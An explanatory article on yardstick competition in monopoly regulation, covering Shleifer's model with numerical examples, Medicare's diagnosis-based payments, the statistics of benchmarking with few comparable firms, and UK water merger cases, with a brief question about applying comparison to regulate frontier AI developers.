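# Yardstick competition and cost benchmarking with few comparable firms, from utilities to frontier AI developers

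## What a regulator learns by comparing monopolies

Yardstick competition is a way of regulating monopolies in which the regulator sets each firm's price, revenue or performance target from the results of similar firms instead of the firm's own. It suits industries such as water supply and electricity distribution, where one company serves each area because a second set of pipes or wires would cost more than competition could save. Customers cannot switch to the company in the next town, but a regulator can compare the two companies' accounts. A company that supplies its customers at a lower cost than its peers keeps the difference, and one that lets its costs rise has to bear the increase. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) set out the version of the idea that economists still start from.

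A regulator judges a firm against a benchmark, a level of cost or performance derived from the results of other firms, called comparators. Suppose a statistical model predicts that a company with a certain number of customers and type of terrain should spend 100 million a year, and the company spends 110 million. Its efficiency ratio, actual cost divided by predicted cost, is 1.10. A ratio below 1 means that the firm spent less than the model predicted. The frontier is the best performance observed or estimated among the comparators. *Benchmarking or Yardstick Regulation*, part of the Regulation Body of Knowledge, an online reference work for regulators, recommends broad measures such as cost per kilowatt-hour over narrow ones such as line maintenance cost per kilowatt-hour. A broad measure leaves the firm free to spend more on equipment to save on repairs.

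### Paying a monopoly whose costs nobody else knows

A regulator can usually find out what a monopoly spent, but it is much harder to know how little it could have spent. Joskow (2014) explains in *Incentive Regulation in Theory and Practice* that a firm's costs depend both on conditions it did not choose, such as whether it serves a city or scattered farms, and on how hard its managers work to keep spending down. The regulator sees only the total, so the firm gains by passing itself off as one with unavoidably high costs, and its managers can blame those conditions for costs caused by their own slackness.

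Under cost-plus (or "cost-of-service") regulation, the regulator audits the accounts and sets prices that cover whatever the firm spent, including a normal return on its capital. Customers never pay for excess profit, but a firm that saves a million loses a million in revenue, so it has no reason to cut costs. Agrell and Bogetoft (2017) point out in *Regulatory Benchmarking* that a generous allowed return also gives the firm a reason to build more than it needs. Under fixed-price regulation, the regulator sets a price in advance and the firm keeps whatever it saves. This gives the firm the strongest possible incentive to cut costs, but the right price is hard to set. A regulator who believes that a well-run firm needs somewhere between 900 and 1,100 must allow 1,100 or risk bankrupting a firm whose costs are that high. If the true figure is 900, customers overpay by 200.

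Joskow puts both schemes into one formula, in which C is the firm's actual cost:

allowed revenue = a + (1 − b) × C

Cost-plus regulation sets a and b to zero. A fixed price sets b to 1, so that actual cost drops out, and a has to cover the efficient cost of the most expensive kind of firm the regulator might face. Values of b between 0 and 1 share savings between the firm and its customers, which encourages some effort but leaves some excess profit. In practice regulators also reset fixed prices every few years based on what firms have spent, and Joskow reports that British utilities appeared to cut costs hardest just after a reset and to ease off as the next one approached. The right level is also hard to set in practice. Denmark's first revenue caps for electricity networks, introduced in 2000, seemed to impose severe efficiency demands, but Agrell and Bogetoft found that companies on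 average used only 80 to 85 percent of the revenue the caps allowed. This may have been partly because many of these companies were owned by their customers and did not want to charge more.

In this formula, a yardstick is a fixed price (b = 1) whose level, a, the regulator sets from other firms' costs instead of guessing.

### Shleifer's model

Shleifer considers several identical monopolies in separate markets. Each starts with the same unit cost and sells a quantity q that depends on its price p. A firm can lower its unit cost to c by spending R(c) on better equipment or methods, and each further reduction costs more than the one before. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, stress that the regulator needs little information. It has to observe each firm's unit cost and cost-reducing expenditure after the fact, but it does not need to know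 the demand curve or the function R.

Start with what would be best for society. Supplying q units costs cq + R(c) in all. Lowering the unit cost by a small step saves that step on every unit, so the saving is q per step. The extra spending per step is −R′(c), the slope of the spending function with its sign reversed (R falls as c rises, so the slope itself is negative). The step is worth taking as long as it saves more than it costs, and the best unit cost is the one at which the two are equal:

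−R′(c) = q

Society also does best when customers pay the unit cost, p = c, because anyone who values another unit at more than it costs to supply will then buy it. That price leaves nothing to cover R(c), so in the model the government pays the firm a lump-sum transfer T.

Knowing these conditions, a regulator might try the obvious rule and set each firm's price at its own unit cost and its transfer at its own spending. The firm's profit is

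(p − c)q − R(c) + T

and with p = c and T = R(c) this is zero whatever c may be. The firm has no reason to prefer an efficient unit cost to a wasteful one. This is cost-plus regulation again.

Shleifer's rule instead sets firm i's price at the average unit cost of all the *other* firms, and its transfer at the average of what those firms spent. Firm i cannot change either number, or the quantity it sells, which is fixed by its price. It can therefore raise its profit only by lowering its own total cost, c × q + R(c). Setting the derivative of profit with respect to c to zero, with p, q and T held constant, gives −R′(c) = q, which is the condition for efficiency. Because the firms are identical, they all end up at the same unit cost, so each firm's price equals its own unit cost, its transfer equals its own spending, and its profit is zero. Armstrong and Sappington state as a theorem that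 this outcome is the only symmetric Nash equilibrium, meaning the only situation in which all firms do the same thing and none could gain by changing course alone.

### An example with numbers

Suppose two firms each sell 100 units and start with a unit cost of 10. Reducing unit cost to c requires spending R(c) = 25(10 − c)², so reaching 9 takes 25 and reaching 8 takes 100. The slope condition is 50(10 − c) = 100, which gives c = 8. The table shows what a firm earns at different unit costs under each scheme when the other firm has reduced its unit cost to 8, which makes the yardstick price 8 and the transfer 100.

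| Own unit cost | Cost of 100 units | Spending R(c) | Total | Profit, cost-plus | Profit, yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | −100 |
| 9 | 900 | 25 | 925 | 0 | −25 |
| 8 | 800 | 100 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 700 | 225 | 925 | 0 | −25 |

Under cost-plus regulation the firm earns zero on every row, so it stays at 10 if changing takes any effort. Under the yardstick it goes to 8, spending 100 to save 200 on running costs, which leaves society 100 better off. The firm receives 800 from customers and 100 from the government, which only covers its total costs of 900, so it keeps none of the gain. Going on to 7 would save another 100 but cost another 125, and under the yardstick the firm would lose money by overspending, just as it would by doing nothing.

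With sales fixed at 100 units, cutting unit cost to 8 is a firm's best choice whatever the other firm does, so it has no reason to hold back in the hope that the other will too. If the other firm's unit cost stays at 10, the yardstick price is 10 and the transfer is zero. A firm that cuts to 8 then takes in 1,000, pays 900 and keeps 100.

When sales depend on price, the firms' choices do affect each other. Suppose customers buy 180 − 10p units, which is again 100 units at a price of 8. If the other firm's unit cost is still 10, the first firm's price is 10, it sells only 80 units, and its best reply is a unit cost of 8.4. The other firm's best reply to 8.4 is 8.08, and further replies converge to 8.

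Few utilities receive a government transfer for their fixed costs, and the model also works without one. The Japanese teaching notes *技術選択とヤードスティック競争* ("Technology choice and yardstick competition"), which use the same quadratic form for R, set each firm's price at the level where a company with the *other* firm's costs would just break even. Each firm again cuts its costs until −R′(c) = q. But the price now also has to cover the spending on cost reduction, so customers buy less and each cut in unit cost is worth less to the firm. With the demand curve above, the price is about 9.11, sales are about 89 units and the unit cost is about 8.22. This is the best result possible without a transfer, though slightly worse than the result with one.

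### Why two firms are enough, on paper

The derivation does not depend on the number of firms. With two, "the average of the others" is the other firm, and the result is as good as with fifty. This is surprising for a method that relies on comparison, and it follows from the assumptions.

The firms must be identical, or the regulator must be able to correct for every difference between them. Suppose one of the two serves hilly country that adds 1 to its unit cost at every level of effort, so its best unit cost is 9. With no correction, it receives a price of 8 and loses 100 a year, while the firm on the plain receives 9 and earns 100, solely because of the terrain. Because sales are fixed in the example, both firms still have a full incentive to cut costs, and only their finances are distorted. Armstrong and Sappington add that in general the effort to cut costs suffers as well. Shleifer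 extended the mechanism to firms with observable differences. Agrell and Bogetoft note that the firms being compared need not be the same, but the regulator has to know or estimate how far their circumstances differ.

The firms must not collude, since two companies that agreed to keep their costs at 10 would each collect a price of 10. The regulator must also keep its word and let a firm that stayed at 10 lose its 100, because making up the loss would mean paying the firm's costs again.

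The example also leaves out luck, so a firm that spends 100 is certain to get a unit cost of 8. It leaves out spillovers too, so no firm's spending lowers another firm's costs. Armstrong and Sappington show why spillovers matter. If firm 1 finds a better method and firm 2 can copy part of it, firm 2's cost falls, which lowers the price firm 1 may charge. Suppose that each reduction of 1 that a firm achieves through its own spending also lowers the other firm's cost by 0.5. The first firm's price then falls by 0.5, so it gains 50 on its 100 units instead of the 100 it would gain without spillovers. It stops at a reduction of 1 through its own spending, although the efficient amount, counting the benefit to both markets, is 3. A yardstick therefore discourages improvements that other firms can easily copy.

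The model also doesn't specify how to summarise the comparators' costs when they differ. Agrell and Bogetoft use the average cost of all firms except the one being judged, and mention the lowest cost among the others as an alternative. In Shleifer's equilibrium the two are equal because every firm has the same cost. When costs differ, an average lets the better firms earn a profit, while under the lowest-cost benchmark every firm except the leader loses money unless it catches up. Both versions exclude the firm's own cost, because if a regulator of two firms averaged over both, each firm would get back half of every pound it wasted.

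### What peers reveal about luck

Real costs depend partly on luck, and the older justification for comparison, which comes from the economics of pay, is that it helps correct for luck. An employer who cannot watch a worker's effort has to pay by results, which also depend partly on chance. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) writes a worker's result as x = e + ε, where e is effort and ε is outside influences, and asks when the employer should let pay depend on a further signal y. He and Steven Shavell separately reached the answer in 1979. Under their informativeness principle, y is worth using if and only if it provides information about what the worker did that x does not. A colleague's result can pass this test even though the worker has no control over it. If the same outside influences affect both workers, the colleague's result is evidence about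 ε, and subtracting an estimate of ε from x gives a better measure of e.

If a water company's costs rise by 7 percent in a year when electricity has become more expensive and its peers' costs have risen by 5 percent on average, only 2 percentage points are left to explain. Without that comparison, the whole increase would look like carelessness.

Holmström (1981), in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (published in a journal in 1982), concluded that comparing agents is useful only for extracting information: "Competition per se is worthless." Nalebuff and Stiglitz (1983), in *Prizes and incentives*, reached the same view with a different model, in which each agent's output is effort multiplied by a condition common to everyone, plus individual noise. They proved that when outputs are statistically independent, the others' results add nothing, and the employer should pay each agent on that agent's output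 alone. When there is a common condition and both it and the noise are normally distributed, the group's average output contains as much information about that condition as the full list of outputs. They illustrate this with an exam of unknown difficulty. A fixed pass mark may turn out to be far too high or too low, but in a large class the average score reveals how hard the exam was.

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, usually share the credit for the idea, though their basic case is different. They showed that paying workers by rank, with one prize for the winner and another for the loser, produces the same efficient effort as paying them by the piece if the workers are indifferent to risk. But luck in that case is independent from one worker to the next, so a rival's result provides no information about a worker's own luck, and a fixed standard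 would work just as well. They argued for ranking because it can be cheaper to see who produced more than to measure how much each worker produced.

Two firms are enough in Shleifer's model because it has no luck specific to each firm. When there is such luck, the number of comparators matters. Suppose a firm's cost varies with shocks shared by all firms, which have variance S, and with its own luck, which has variance L. If the regulator judges the firm alone, the noise in its result has variance S + L. Subtracting the average cost of m similar firms removes S but adds their luck, leaving a variance of L(1 + 1/m). With one comparator that is 2L, so the comparison reduces noise only if S exceeds L. With ten, S need only exceed a tenth of L. A regulator can reduce the noise further by giving the peers' average less than full weight, but it has to know S and L to choose the weight.

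A regulator can also use the similarity between firms to encourage honest cost reports. Armstrong and Sappington describe a regulator who cannot check costs and asks two firms whether theirs are high or low. A firm that answers "high" may charge a high price, but it also receives a bonus if the other firm answers "high" and pays a penalty if the other answers "low". The regulator sets the bonus and penalty so that they cancel out on average for a firm whose costs really are high. Because the firms are similar, a low-cost firm is more likely than a high-cost one to be paired with a low-cost firm, so it expects to lose money if it lies.

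Suppose a firm could gain 200 by lying about its costs. If a low-cost firm's neighbour has low costs 80 percent of the time, and a high-cost firm's neighbour has low costs 20 percent of the time, a bonus of about 67 and a penalty of about 267 are enough to deter the lie. If those figures are 55 and 45 percent, the bonus has to be 900 and the penalty 1,100. In theory, then, even a slight similarity between firms is enough to deter lying, provided that the firms do not mind risk and the regulator can impose penalties of any size. Neither condition is likely to hold for a real utility.

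### Medicare's payments by diagnosis

Shleifer described the mechanism as "very similar" to the way Medicare, the US government's health insurance, mainly for people over 65, had begun to pay hospitals. *Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition* (Tangerås, 2002) describes the change. Until 1983 Medicare reimbursed hospitals after treatment for charges it judged reasonable. To try to curb escalating hospital costs, the government then introduced the Prospective Payment System, which paid hospitals a flat rate for each admission. Medicare based the rate on the nationwide average cost of treating patients in the same diagnostic group, adjusted for local wages and for urban or rural location. If the rate for an operation is 5,000 dollars, a hospital that performs it for 4,500 keeps 500. As hospitals cut their costs, the average falls and the rates follow, which passes the savings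 to taxpayers.

Hospitals were unusually well suited to comparison. There were thousands of them, so no single hospital could noticeably shift the national average. Sorting patients by diagnosis also removed much of the cost difference between a hospital that mostly sets broken wrists and one that mostly operates on hearts.

The average hospital stay of a Medicare patient fell by a fourth between 1980 and 1985. Tangerås cites this as a sign of the new payment system's apparent success in reducing inpatient spending, and the system probably deserves some of the credit. But it is hard to tell from this how much money the system saved. The new payments began only in 1983, and days in hospital are only a rough measure of cost because the last days of a stay tend to be the cheapest.

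A flat rate also rewards a hospital for sending patients home too soon. But it pays for every admission, which gives a hospital a reason to treat patients well if that attracts more of them, and theory alone does not predict which effect is stronger. The studies that Tangerås reviews, published between 1987 and 1991, found no sign that patients were sicker at discharge than before and little evidence that care had become worse. He adds that the resulting quality would be right only by coincidence, because the payment rule is not designed to achieve it. In Shleifer's model all firms sell the same product, but where a cheaper service can also be a worse one, a regulator who compares only costs may reward the wrong firm.

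A regulator of frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, would face the same shortage of information. To learn whether a safeguard is affordable, or how much testing a careful company would do, the regulator has to rely largely on the companies, which know far more than it does. Comparing them with one another is an obvious remedy, but there are only a few of them, they differ in ways that outsiders find hard to measure, and the main concern is safety, which is much harder to observe than the cost of a unit of water. Could a regulator who knows less than any of these companies still use comparison to hold them to credible standards of safety and cost?

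## Deciding whether there are enough comparable firms

Shleifer's two firms are enough only because they are identical and luck plays no part in their costs. With real firms, a regulator has to assess the comparators before relying on them, and they can fall short in several ways. If there are only a few, their average cost may be noisy because each firm's luck affects it. The firms may differ in ways that nobody has measured, such as the kind of rock they dig through. There may also be too few firms to estimate how much a measured difference, such as population density, should add to a firm's costs. Adding more firms reduces the noise and helps the regulator estimate the effects of measured differences, but it doesn't correct for unmeasured ones.

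### What more firms can and cannot fix

Suppose a regulator has allowed for every cost driver (a measurable condition that raises or lowers cost), and the costs of equally efficient firms still vary around the predicted level with a standard deviation of 10 percent. If this unexplained variation is normally distributed, about two in three firms have costs within 10 percent of the prediction. The regulator compares each firm with the leave-one-out average, which is the average for all the other firms.

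With n firms, the average covers n − 1 of them, so its standard error is

10% ÷ √(n − 1)

What the regulator acts on, however, is the gap between the firm and the average. The standard error of that gap is the square root of the earlier formula for luck, L(1 + 1/m), with m = n − 1 comparators:

10% × √(1 + 1/(n − 1))

| Number of firms | Error in the leave-one-out average | Error in one firm's gap to that average | How much cheaper than average the best firm looks, if all are equally efficient |
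|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.0% | 14.1% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 5.8% | 11.5% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 11.2% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 10.5% | 15.4% |
| 17 | 2.5% | 10.3% | 17.9% |

Going from two firms to seventeen cuts the error in the yardstick by three quarters. But the error in the gap between one firm's cost and the yardstick falls only from 14.1 to 10.3 percent, and no number of comparators can bring it below 10, because a more precise average doesn't remove the effect of the firm's own peculiarities. Even with seventeen firms, a firm of ordinary efficiency has about a one in six chance of appearing at least 10 percent more expensive than its peers.

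How much this matters depends on what causes the peculiarities. If they are mostly temporary, such as a burst main one year and a mild winter the next, averaging several years of results will remove them. If they come from lasting differences between firms, such as difficult ground, averaging will not remove them, and in the accounts they will look the same as lasting waste. To tell the two apart, the regulator needs to know more about the firm.

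A regulator that can roughly estimate how much of the scatter is real can act on only part of each gap. If true differences in efficiency and noise each have a standard deviation of 10 percent, then on average half of any measured gap is real, and a firm that looks 20 percent too expensive is probably about 10 percent too expensive. Regulators have sometimes been this cautious. *The role of benchmarking in incentive regulation* (Pollitt, 2026) reports that British electricity networks had to remove only 75 percent of their measured inefficiency by the second year of the 2000–2005 price control.

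### Luck at the top of the ranking

Many regulators set their targets from the best performers instead of the average, which creates the problem shown in the table's last column. Suppose all the firms are equally efficient and their ranking reflects only luck and heterogeneity. The best of five then looks about 11.6 percent cheaper than average, and the best of seventeen about 18 percent. A regulator who told every firm to match the leader would be demanding savings that the other firms could not sustain, and probably the leader couldn't either. More comparators make this bias worse, because the luckiest of seventeen firms is usually luckier than the luckiest of five.

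A target further down the ranking is too demanding by a smaller margin. Under the same assumptions, requiring firms to match the one three quarters of the way up would be about 5 percent too demanding with five firms and about 6 percent with seventeen.

The economics consultancy Oxera raised the same concern in *Has yardstick competition had its day?* (2005). When a model leaves a lot of variation unexplained, a regulator who measures firms against the frontier can mistake that variation for inefficiency and set harsh price caps. Oxera added that this danger grows as yardstick competition succeeds, because the large early gaps between firms close and noise makes up a bigger share of what remains. It also argued that any credible and achievable target gives a firm a reason to beat it, as long as the firm keeps part of the extra savings. On that view, a regulator loses little by using the average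 instead of the frontier.

That argument is right about incentives but leaves out the effect on customers. If the firms really differ in efficiency, a target set at the average lets the better ones keep profit that a tougher target would have passed on to customers. Just after privatisation, when British utilities had years of slack to remove, a target that was too demanding was probably a smaller risk than one that was too lenient. A regulator can get some idea of whether the differences in efficiency are real by checking whether the same firm leads every year. A lead due to luck tends not to last, though a firm with unusually easy territory would also stay at the top.

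### Correcting for differences uses up firms

Accounting for more of the differences between firms means adding cost drivers to the benchmark, and estimating the effect of each added driver requires data from more firms. Suppose there are only two firms, one in a city and one in the countryside, and the rural firm spends 15 percent more per customer. The difference could be due to long pipes between scattered houses, poor management, or both, and data from two firms are not enough to separate these causes.

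The earlier formula extends to this case. If a regulator uses n firms to estimate the effects of k drivers, and predicts each firm's cost from the others, the error in a typical firm's gap is roughly

10% × √(n ÷ (n − k − 1))

With no drivers, this gives the figures in the table. With seventeen firms and three drivers, the error is 11.4 percent, so the drivers are worth including if they reduce the unexplained scatter by about a tenth. With five firms and three drivers, the error is 22.4 percent, twice what it was without drivers, so they have to halve the scatter just to bring the error back to its original level. With five firms and four drivers, the method fails because a model fitted to all five would match every firm's costs exactly, and every efficiency ratio would be 1 however much money the firms had wasted.

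Pollitt describes a milder version of this in practice. Adding variables to a benchmarking model raises the firms' efficiency scores, because each firm then has fewer others like it. Pollitt advises starting with a few variables, asking the companies which others matter, and testing their answers against the data. More elaborate statistical methods do not overcome the shortage of comparable firms, and Pollitt notes that they often fail to give usable results on small samples.

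Ofwat, the economic regulator of water companies in England and Wales, faced this shortage in its 2014 price review. It had eighteen companies from which to model the cost of supplying water but only ten for wastewater, and it found robust wastewater models harder to develop, at least partly because there were fewer companies. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reports this in its merger decision *Anticipated acquisition by Severn Trent Plc of Dee Valley Group plc* (2016).

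Firms also have to differ in each cost driver, and the drivers must not vary too closely together. If every company has the same population density, nobody can estimate how density affects costs. If the sparsely populated companies are also the hilly ones, it is impossible to tell from the data whether distance or pumping raises their costs. Ofwat checks for this second problem with the variance inflation factor, which compares the variance of a driver's estimated effect with what it would be if that driver were unrelated to the others. When the other drivers predict 90 percent of the variation in density, the factor is 10. The CMA's *Completed acquisition by Pennon Group plc of Bristol Water Holdings UK Limited* (2022) reports Ofwat's rule of thumb that a factor above 4 is a medium risk and one above 10 is harmful.

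### Extra years and extra licences

A regulator with few firms can add more years of data. Seventeen companies over eleven years make 187 observations, which sounds like plenty. But density, terrain and the age of a network hardly change in a decade, so most of the later observations repeat the first. Let ρ be the share of unexplained variance that belongs permanently to the company. For estimating the effect of a driver that stays constant, T years of data on n firms are worth about

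n × T ÷ (1 + (T − 1) × ρ)

independent observations. If ρ is 0.9, the 187 observations are worth about 19, and eleven years of data on five firms are worth 5.5. If ρ is 0.5 the five firms are worth about 9. Extra years are more useful for other purposes. They average out one-year accidents, show how fast costs are falling across the industry, and help to estimate the effect of conditions that do change, such as energy prices.

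Counting licences can mislead in the same way. Pollitt reports that Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, had fourteen electricity distribution networks to compare in its review for 2005–10, but only seven independent owners. Ofwat (2016), in its opinion on the Dee Valley merger, said that companies under the same ownership tend to have similar management practices and so behave alike. If each owner had two networks, and half of the unexplained variance came from how the owner ran them, the fourteen would provide about as much information as nine independent firms. Shared ownership also weakens the incentive to control costs. If one network's allowance depends on its sister's costs, an owner that lets costs rise at the sister gets some of the money back through that allowance, so the leave-one-out average has to leave out the whole group.

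### The merger test for water companies

When two firms propose to merge, the authorities have to decide how much losing one comparator would matter. Water companies in different parts of England do not compete for household customers, so the usual merger test, whether the merger would reduce competition, would miss most of the harm. Under the law on water mergers, the authorities instead assess whether the merger would prejudice Ofwat's ability to compare companies.

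The special rules apply when both companies have a turnover above £10 million. Until November 2015, every such merger had to go to an in-depth, or "phase 2", investigation. Since then, the CMA can clear a merger after a shorter phase 1 review, or accept undertakings from the buyer that deal with the problem. In phase 1, it asks whether there is a realistic prospect that the merger will make comparisons worse, and then whether the damage is serious enough to count as prejudice. Ofwat must give an opinion, and the CMA attaches significant weight to it. Benefits to customers can outweigh the prejudice, but only if they are lower prices, better quality, more choice or more innovation, and would be unlikely without the merger. The CMA applied this test in May 2024, in the most recent of the cases below.

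One of the two kinds of damage the authorities look for in a merger is a weaker benchmark. Under the "static" method, they rerun the last price review, treating the merging companies as one company whose performance is the weighted average of the two, and calculate how much more the whole industry would have received. Under the "forward-looking" method, they use past movements in the rankings to estimate how likely each company is to help set future benchmarks.

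Under both methods, a merger can tighten the benchmark even though no company has become more efficient, which Ofwat calls a "formula effect". With seventeen companies, the upper quartile is the performance of the fifth in the ranking. With sixteen, it lies a quarter of the way from the fifth to the fourth. Suppose the fourth, fifth and sixth companies have efficiency ratios of 0.92, 0.96 and 1.00. If a merger removes a company from the bottom half of the ranking, the benchmark tightens from 0.96 to 0.95. If one of the top four instead loses its high ranking by merging with a weak company, the benchmark loosens to 0.99. Ofwat argues that only the loosening is real, because a merger cannot add to anyone's knowledge of good performance. In an earlier case, Pennon's purchase of Bournemouth Water in 2015, the CMA likewise concentrated on the scenarios that showed harm and did not subtract the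 apparent gains.

The other kind of damage is a loss of precision in the cost models. In the "general" approach, officials consider only the fall in the number of companies. By the arithmetic above, going from seventeen firms to sixteen increases the error in a leave-one-out average by about 3 percent. In the "specific" approach, they re-estimate the models with the two companies' data combined. They also check how much the merger reduces the variation between companies in each cost driver. In the Bournemouth case, the CMA treated a fall of more than 10 percent as a possible problem.

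### South East and Mid Kent, 2007

The merger of South East Water and Mid Kent Water reduced the number of companies from 22 to 21. The Competition Commission, the CMA's predecessor, found that both ranked near the middle of the industry and that neither was likely to set a benchmark at the next review. It therefore concentrated on the precision of Ofwat's models. It began by comparing their theoretical precision with 22 companies and with 21, and converted the difference into an estimated cost to customers.

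Horncastle and Kumbhakar, who worked with the buyer's adviser, Oxera, objected to that starting point in *A liquid market for mergers?* (2007). A merger removes two companies but also creates a new one, so the estimates can become more or less precise, and only re-estimation shows which. When they combined the two companies' data, the estimated effects of the cost drivers stayed within their range since 2000/01. The industry's estimated gap to the frontier changed by about 0.2 percent.

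The Competition Commission concluded that the merger of South East Water and Mid Kent Water would probably make cost comparisons slightly less precise, and that price caps across England and Wales would probably be higher as a result. Under the remedy in *Completed water merger between South East Water Limited and Mid Kent Water*, the two companies had to cut their customers' bills by a total of £4 million in 2008/09 and accept prices at the next review that reflected £3.1 million a year of merger savings.

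The remedy did not match the harm very well. Higher price caps would have cost customers across England and Wales, but the refund went only to customers of the two merging companies. The CMA later confirmed that the undertakings had expired, while the loss of the comparator was permanent.

### Severn Trent and Dee Valley, 2016

The CMA cleared the merger of Severn Trent and Dee Valley Water in December 2016 without a remedy. Dee Valley had about 122,000 customers and a regulated turnover of £25 million, against £1.5 billion for Severn Trent. Severn Trent's consultants estimated that weaker wholesale cost benchmarks could cause £3.3 million of harm over thirty years, but only in one scenario. They also estimated possible harm of up to £3.5 million over five years from retail costs and £0.3–0.4 million from the target for supply interruptions. Ofwat checked the figures and found them reasonable,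 though the CMA noticed an error that made the retail figure too high.

On precision, the merger reduced the variation between companies by more than 10 percent for three of the eighteen variables in Ofwat's models. Ofwat dismissed one of these, the share of properties with low water pressure, because Dee Valley performed too poorly on it to be much use as a benchmark. This is a weak reason when the aim is to estimate how much a cost driver adds to costs, since an unusual company can be the most informative one. But Ofwat had already said that its models would still work after one or two mergers.

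The CMA's main comparison was with the Bournemouth case, where the estimated harm was larger: up to £9 million from wholesale cost benchmarks, £15–23 million from service targets and £1–4 million from a customer service measure. After an in-depth investigation, the CMA had decided that this harm did not amount to prejudice, partly because some comparative information would remain after that merger.

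### Pennon and Bristol, 2021–22

Pennon, which owns South West Water, bought Bristol Water in June 2021. At the 2019 price review, South West had been in the upper quartile and Bristol had not, and the combined company would have fallen outside it. Without savings from the merger, the static method therefore showed higher allowances for the industry. Oxera, advising Pennon, put more weight on the forward-looking method, under which more than 90 percent of its scenarios showed lower allowances. Ofwat changed some of Oxera's assumptions and found that the merger would raise allowances over 25 years.

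Ofwat calculated that at least 90 percent of the difference between its estimate and Oxera's came from how many comparators each side counted. Oxera used sixteen companies, while Ofwat used seventeen because it included Dee Valley and its successor Hafren Dyfrdwy, which belonged to Severn Trent. Since the direction of the estimate depends on whether one small subsidiary counts as a company, it supports only a weak conclusion about customers' bills. The CMA accepted both sides' assumptions as broadly reasonable and noted that some of the results showed harm. It also gave weight to the static method because rankings tend to persist.

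The CMA also looked at individual companies and found that combining the two sets of data changed some companies' predicted costs by more than 1 percent, the threshold at which Ofwat lets a company claim for special circumstances. Pennon replied that these changes were small compared with the uncertainty in the predictions. That is a fair statistical point, but an allowance that is 1 percent too low costs a company the same amount whether or not the error is statistically significant.

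In December 2021 the CMA found a realistic prospect of prejudice. The published decision omits the estimated sums because they are commercially confidential. Pennon offered to keep separate price controls for Bristol, except for some incentive rates and performance targets that would normally be the same across its water businesses. The CMA accepted the offer in 2022.

### Pennon and Sutton and East Surrey, 2024

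In January 2024 Pennon bought the owner of Sutton and East Surrey Water (SES), which serves about 750,000 people. Both sides' estimates of the general loss of precision were between 0 and 5 percent. But under the specific approach, Oxera found that combining the companies narrowed the models' confidence intervals by 5–10 percent on average.

The CMA's *Completed Acquisition by Pennon Group Plc of Sumisho Osaka Gas Water UK* (2024) explains why a model that fits better after a merger may be no improvement. Suppose two companies work in similar conditions but have very different costs. One of them may be much less efficient, or the model may lack an important cost driver, and either would be worth knowing. Merging the two leaves one company with costs near the average, and the model fits better because the difference between them no longer appears in the data. The CMA therefore gave more weight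 to the general approach, which always shows a loss.

SES was also among the industry's leaders on several measures of service, so its disappearance could have made targets easier for every company. Its customers had unusually low bills and low deprivation, which made it useful for estimating how much bad debt a company should expect. The CMA again found a realistic prospect of prejudice, and the sums are again confidential. In June 2024 the CMA accepted Pennon's undertaking to report separately on SES, so that Ofwat could keep a separate wholesale price control for it. Pennon also promised to share half of the forecast savings with customers.

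Neither Pennon finding is as strong as evidence of harm as the findings of an in-depth investigation could have been. The test required only a realistic prospect of harm, which is a low standard, and in the SES case Pennon accepted that it was met in order to settle faster. The remedies are also harder to defend given Ofwat's earlier reasoning. In 2016 Ofwat treated Dee Valley as a completely lost comparator, even though Severn Trent planned to keep a separate Welsh licence. Separate accounts for Bristol and SES preserve data on their different terrain and customers, which helps to estimate how such factors affect costs. But they cannot preserve an independent management that might have found a better way of doing things.

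### The case that a lost comparator costs little

In *Reducing regulatory judgement* (2011), Oxera argued that regulators were protecting the number of companies when they should have been improving their methods. Ofwat then estimated separate models for each part of the business, using a single year of data. Oxera drew on Kumbhakar and Horncastle's *Improving the econometric precision of regulatory models* (2010), which used eight years of data on the 22 companies. Pooling the years made cost predictions much more precise. Replacing two of the companies with one merged company hardly changed the precision, which was still considerably better than Ofwat's method achieved with all 22. Oxera concluded that a regulator using such data could manage with far fewer independent companies.

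It also pointed out that the protection has drawbacks, since blocking mergers may prevent savings from larger scale, and managers who need not fear a takeover have less reason to perform well. In the South East case, the Competition Commission estimated the benefits of lower costs and cheaper finance at around £4 million a year and described the loss of precision as small.

The authorities accepted part of this argument. In 2007 the Commission saw scope for Ofwat to use several years of data, but it was not persuaded that better methods would much change its view of how much harm losing a comparator would do. When Pennon argued in the Bristol case that Ofwat could regulate effectively with far fewer companies, the CMA did not find it credible that Ofwat could do so without substantially rethinking its methods. In the SES case, neither Pennon nor Ofwat submitted anything on the point.

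These replies are mostly about what Ofwat could do in time for the next review, and they leave Oxera's statistical argument largely unanswered. That argument is weak because it compares datasets that differ in both the number of years and the number of companies. Eight years of data on 21 companies may well be more useful than one year on 22, but that shows the value of the extra years, not that losing a company does no harm. Ofwat also couldn't offset another merger by making the same improvement again, because its models for the 2024 price review already used eleven years of data. And if companies' peculiarities persist from year to year, the extra years add less information about density and terrain than one would expect from the number of observations.

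Oxera's evidence also comes from an industry with 22 companies. Going from 22 to 21 raises the error in a leave-one-out average by about 2.5 percent, which a better model could easily offset. Going from five to four raises it by about 15 percent, and from three to two by 41 percent. Losing one of five firms also leaves too few to estimate the effects of three cost drivers and still learn anything about efficiency.

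## Building a cost benchmark, step by step

A regulator with enough comparable firms still has to use their accounts to work out how much each firm may collect. Most experience with this comes from electricity distributors, which run the local wires between the high-voltage grid and customers. The regulator decides which costs to compare, corrects the accounts, picks the cost drivers, estimates what each firm should have spent, sets a target and gives the firms time to reach it. Most of these steps involve judgement, so two regulators with the same data can set very different allowances.

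### Which costs to compare

Operating costs are a company's running expenses, such as wages, repairs and tree-cutting. Capital costs are the depreciation of its long-lived assets plus a return on the money invested in them. Operating costs are easier to compare, since capital costs in any one year depend heavily on when the company last rebuilt its network. According to a survey that Pollitt cites, 63 percent of the EU countries that benchmark efficiency do so for operating costs and 37 percent for total costs.

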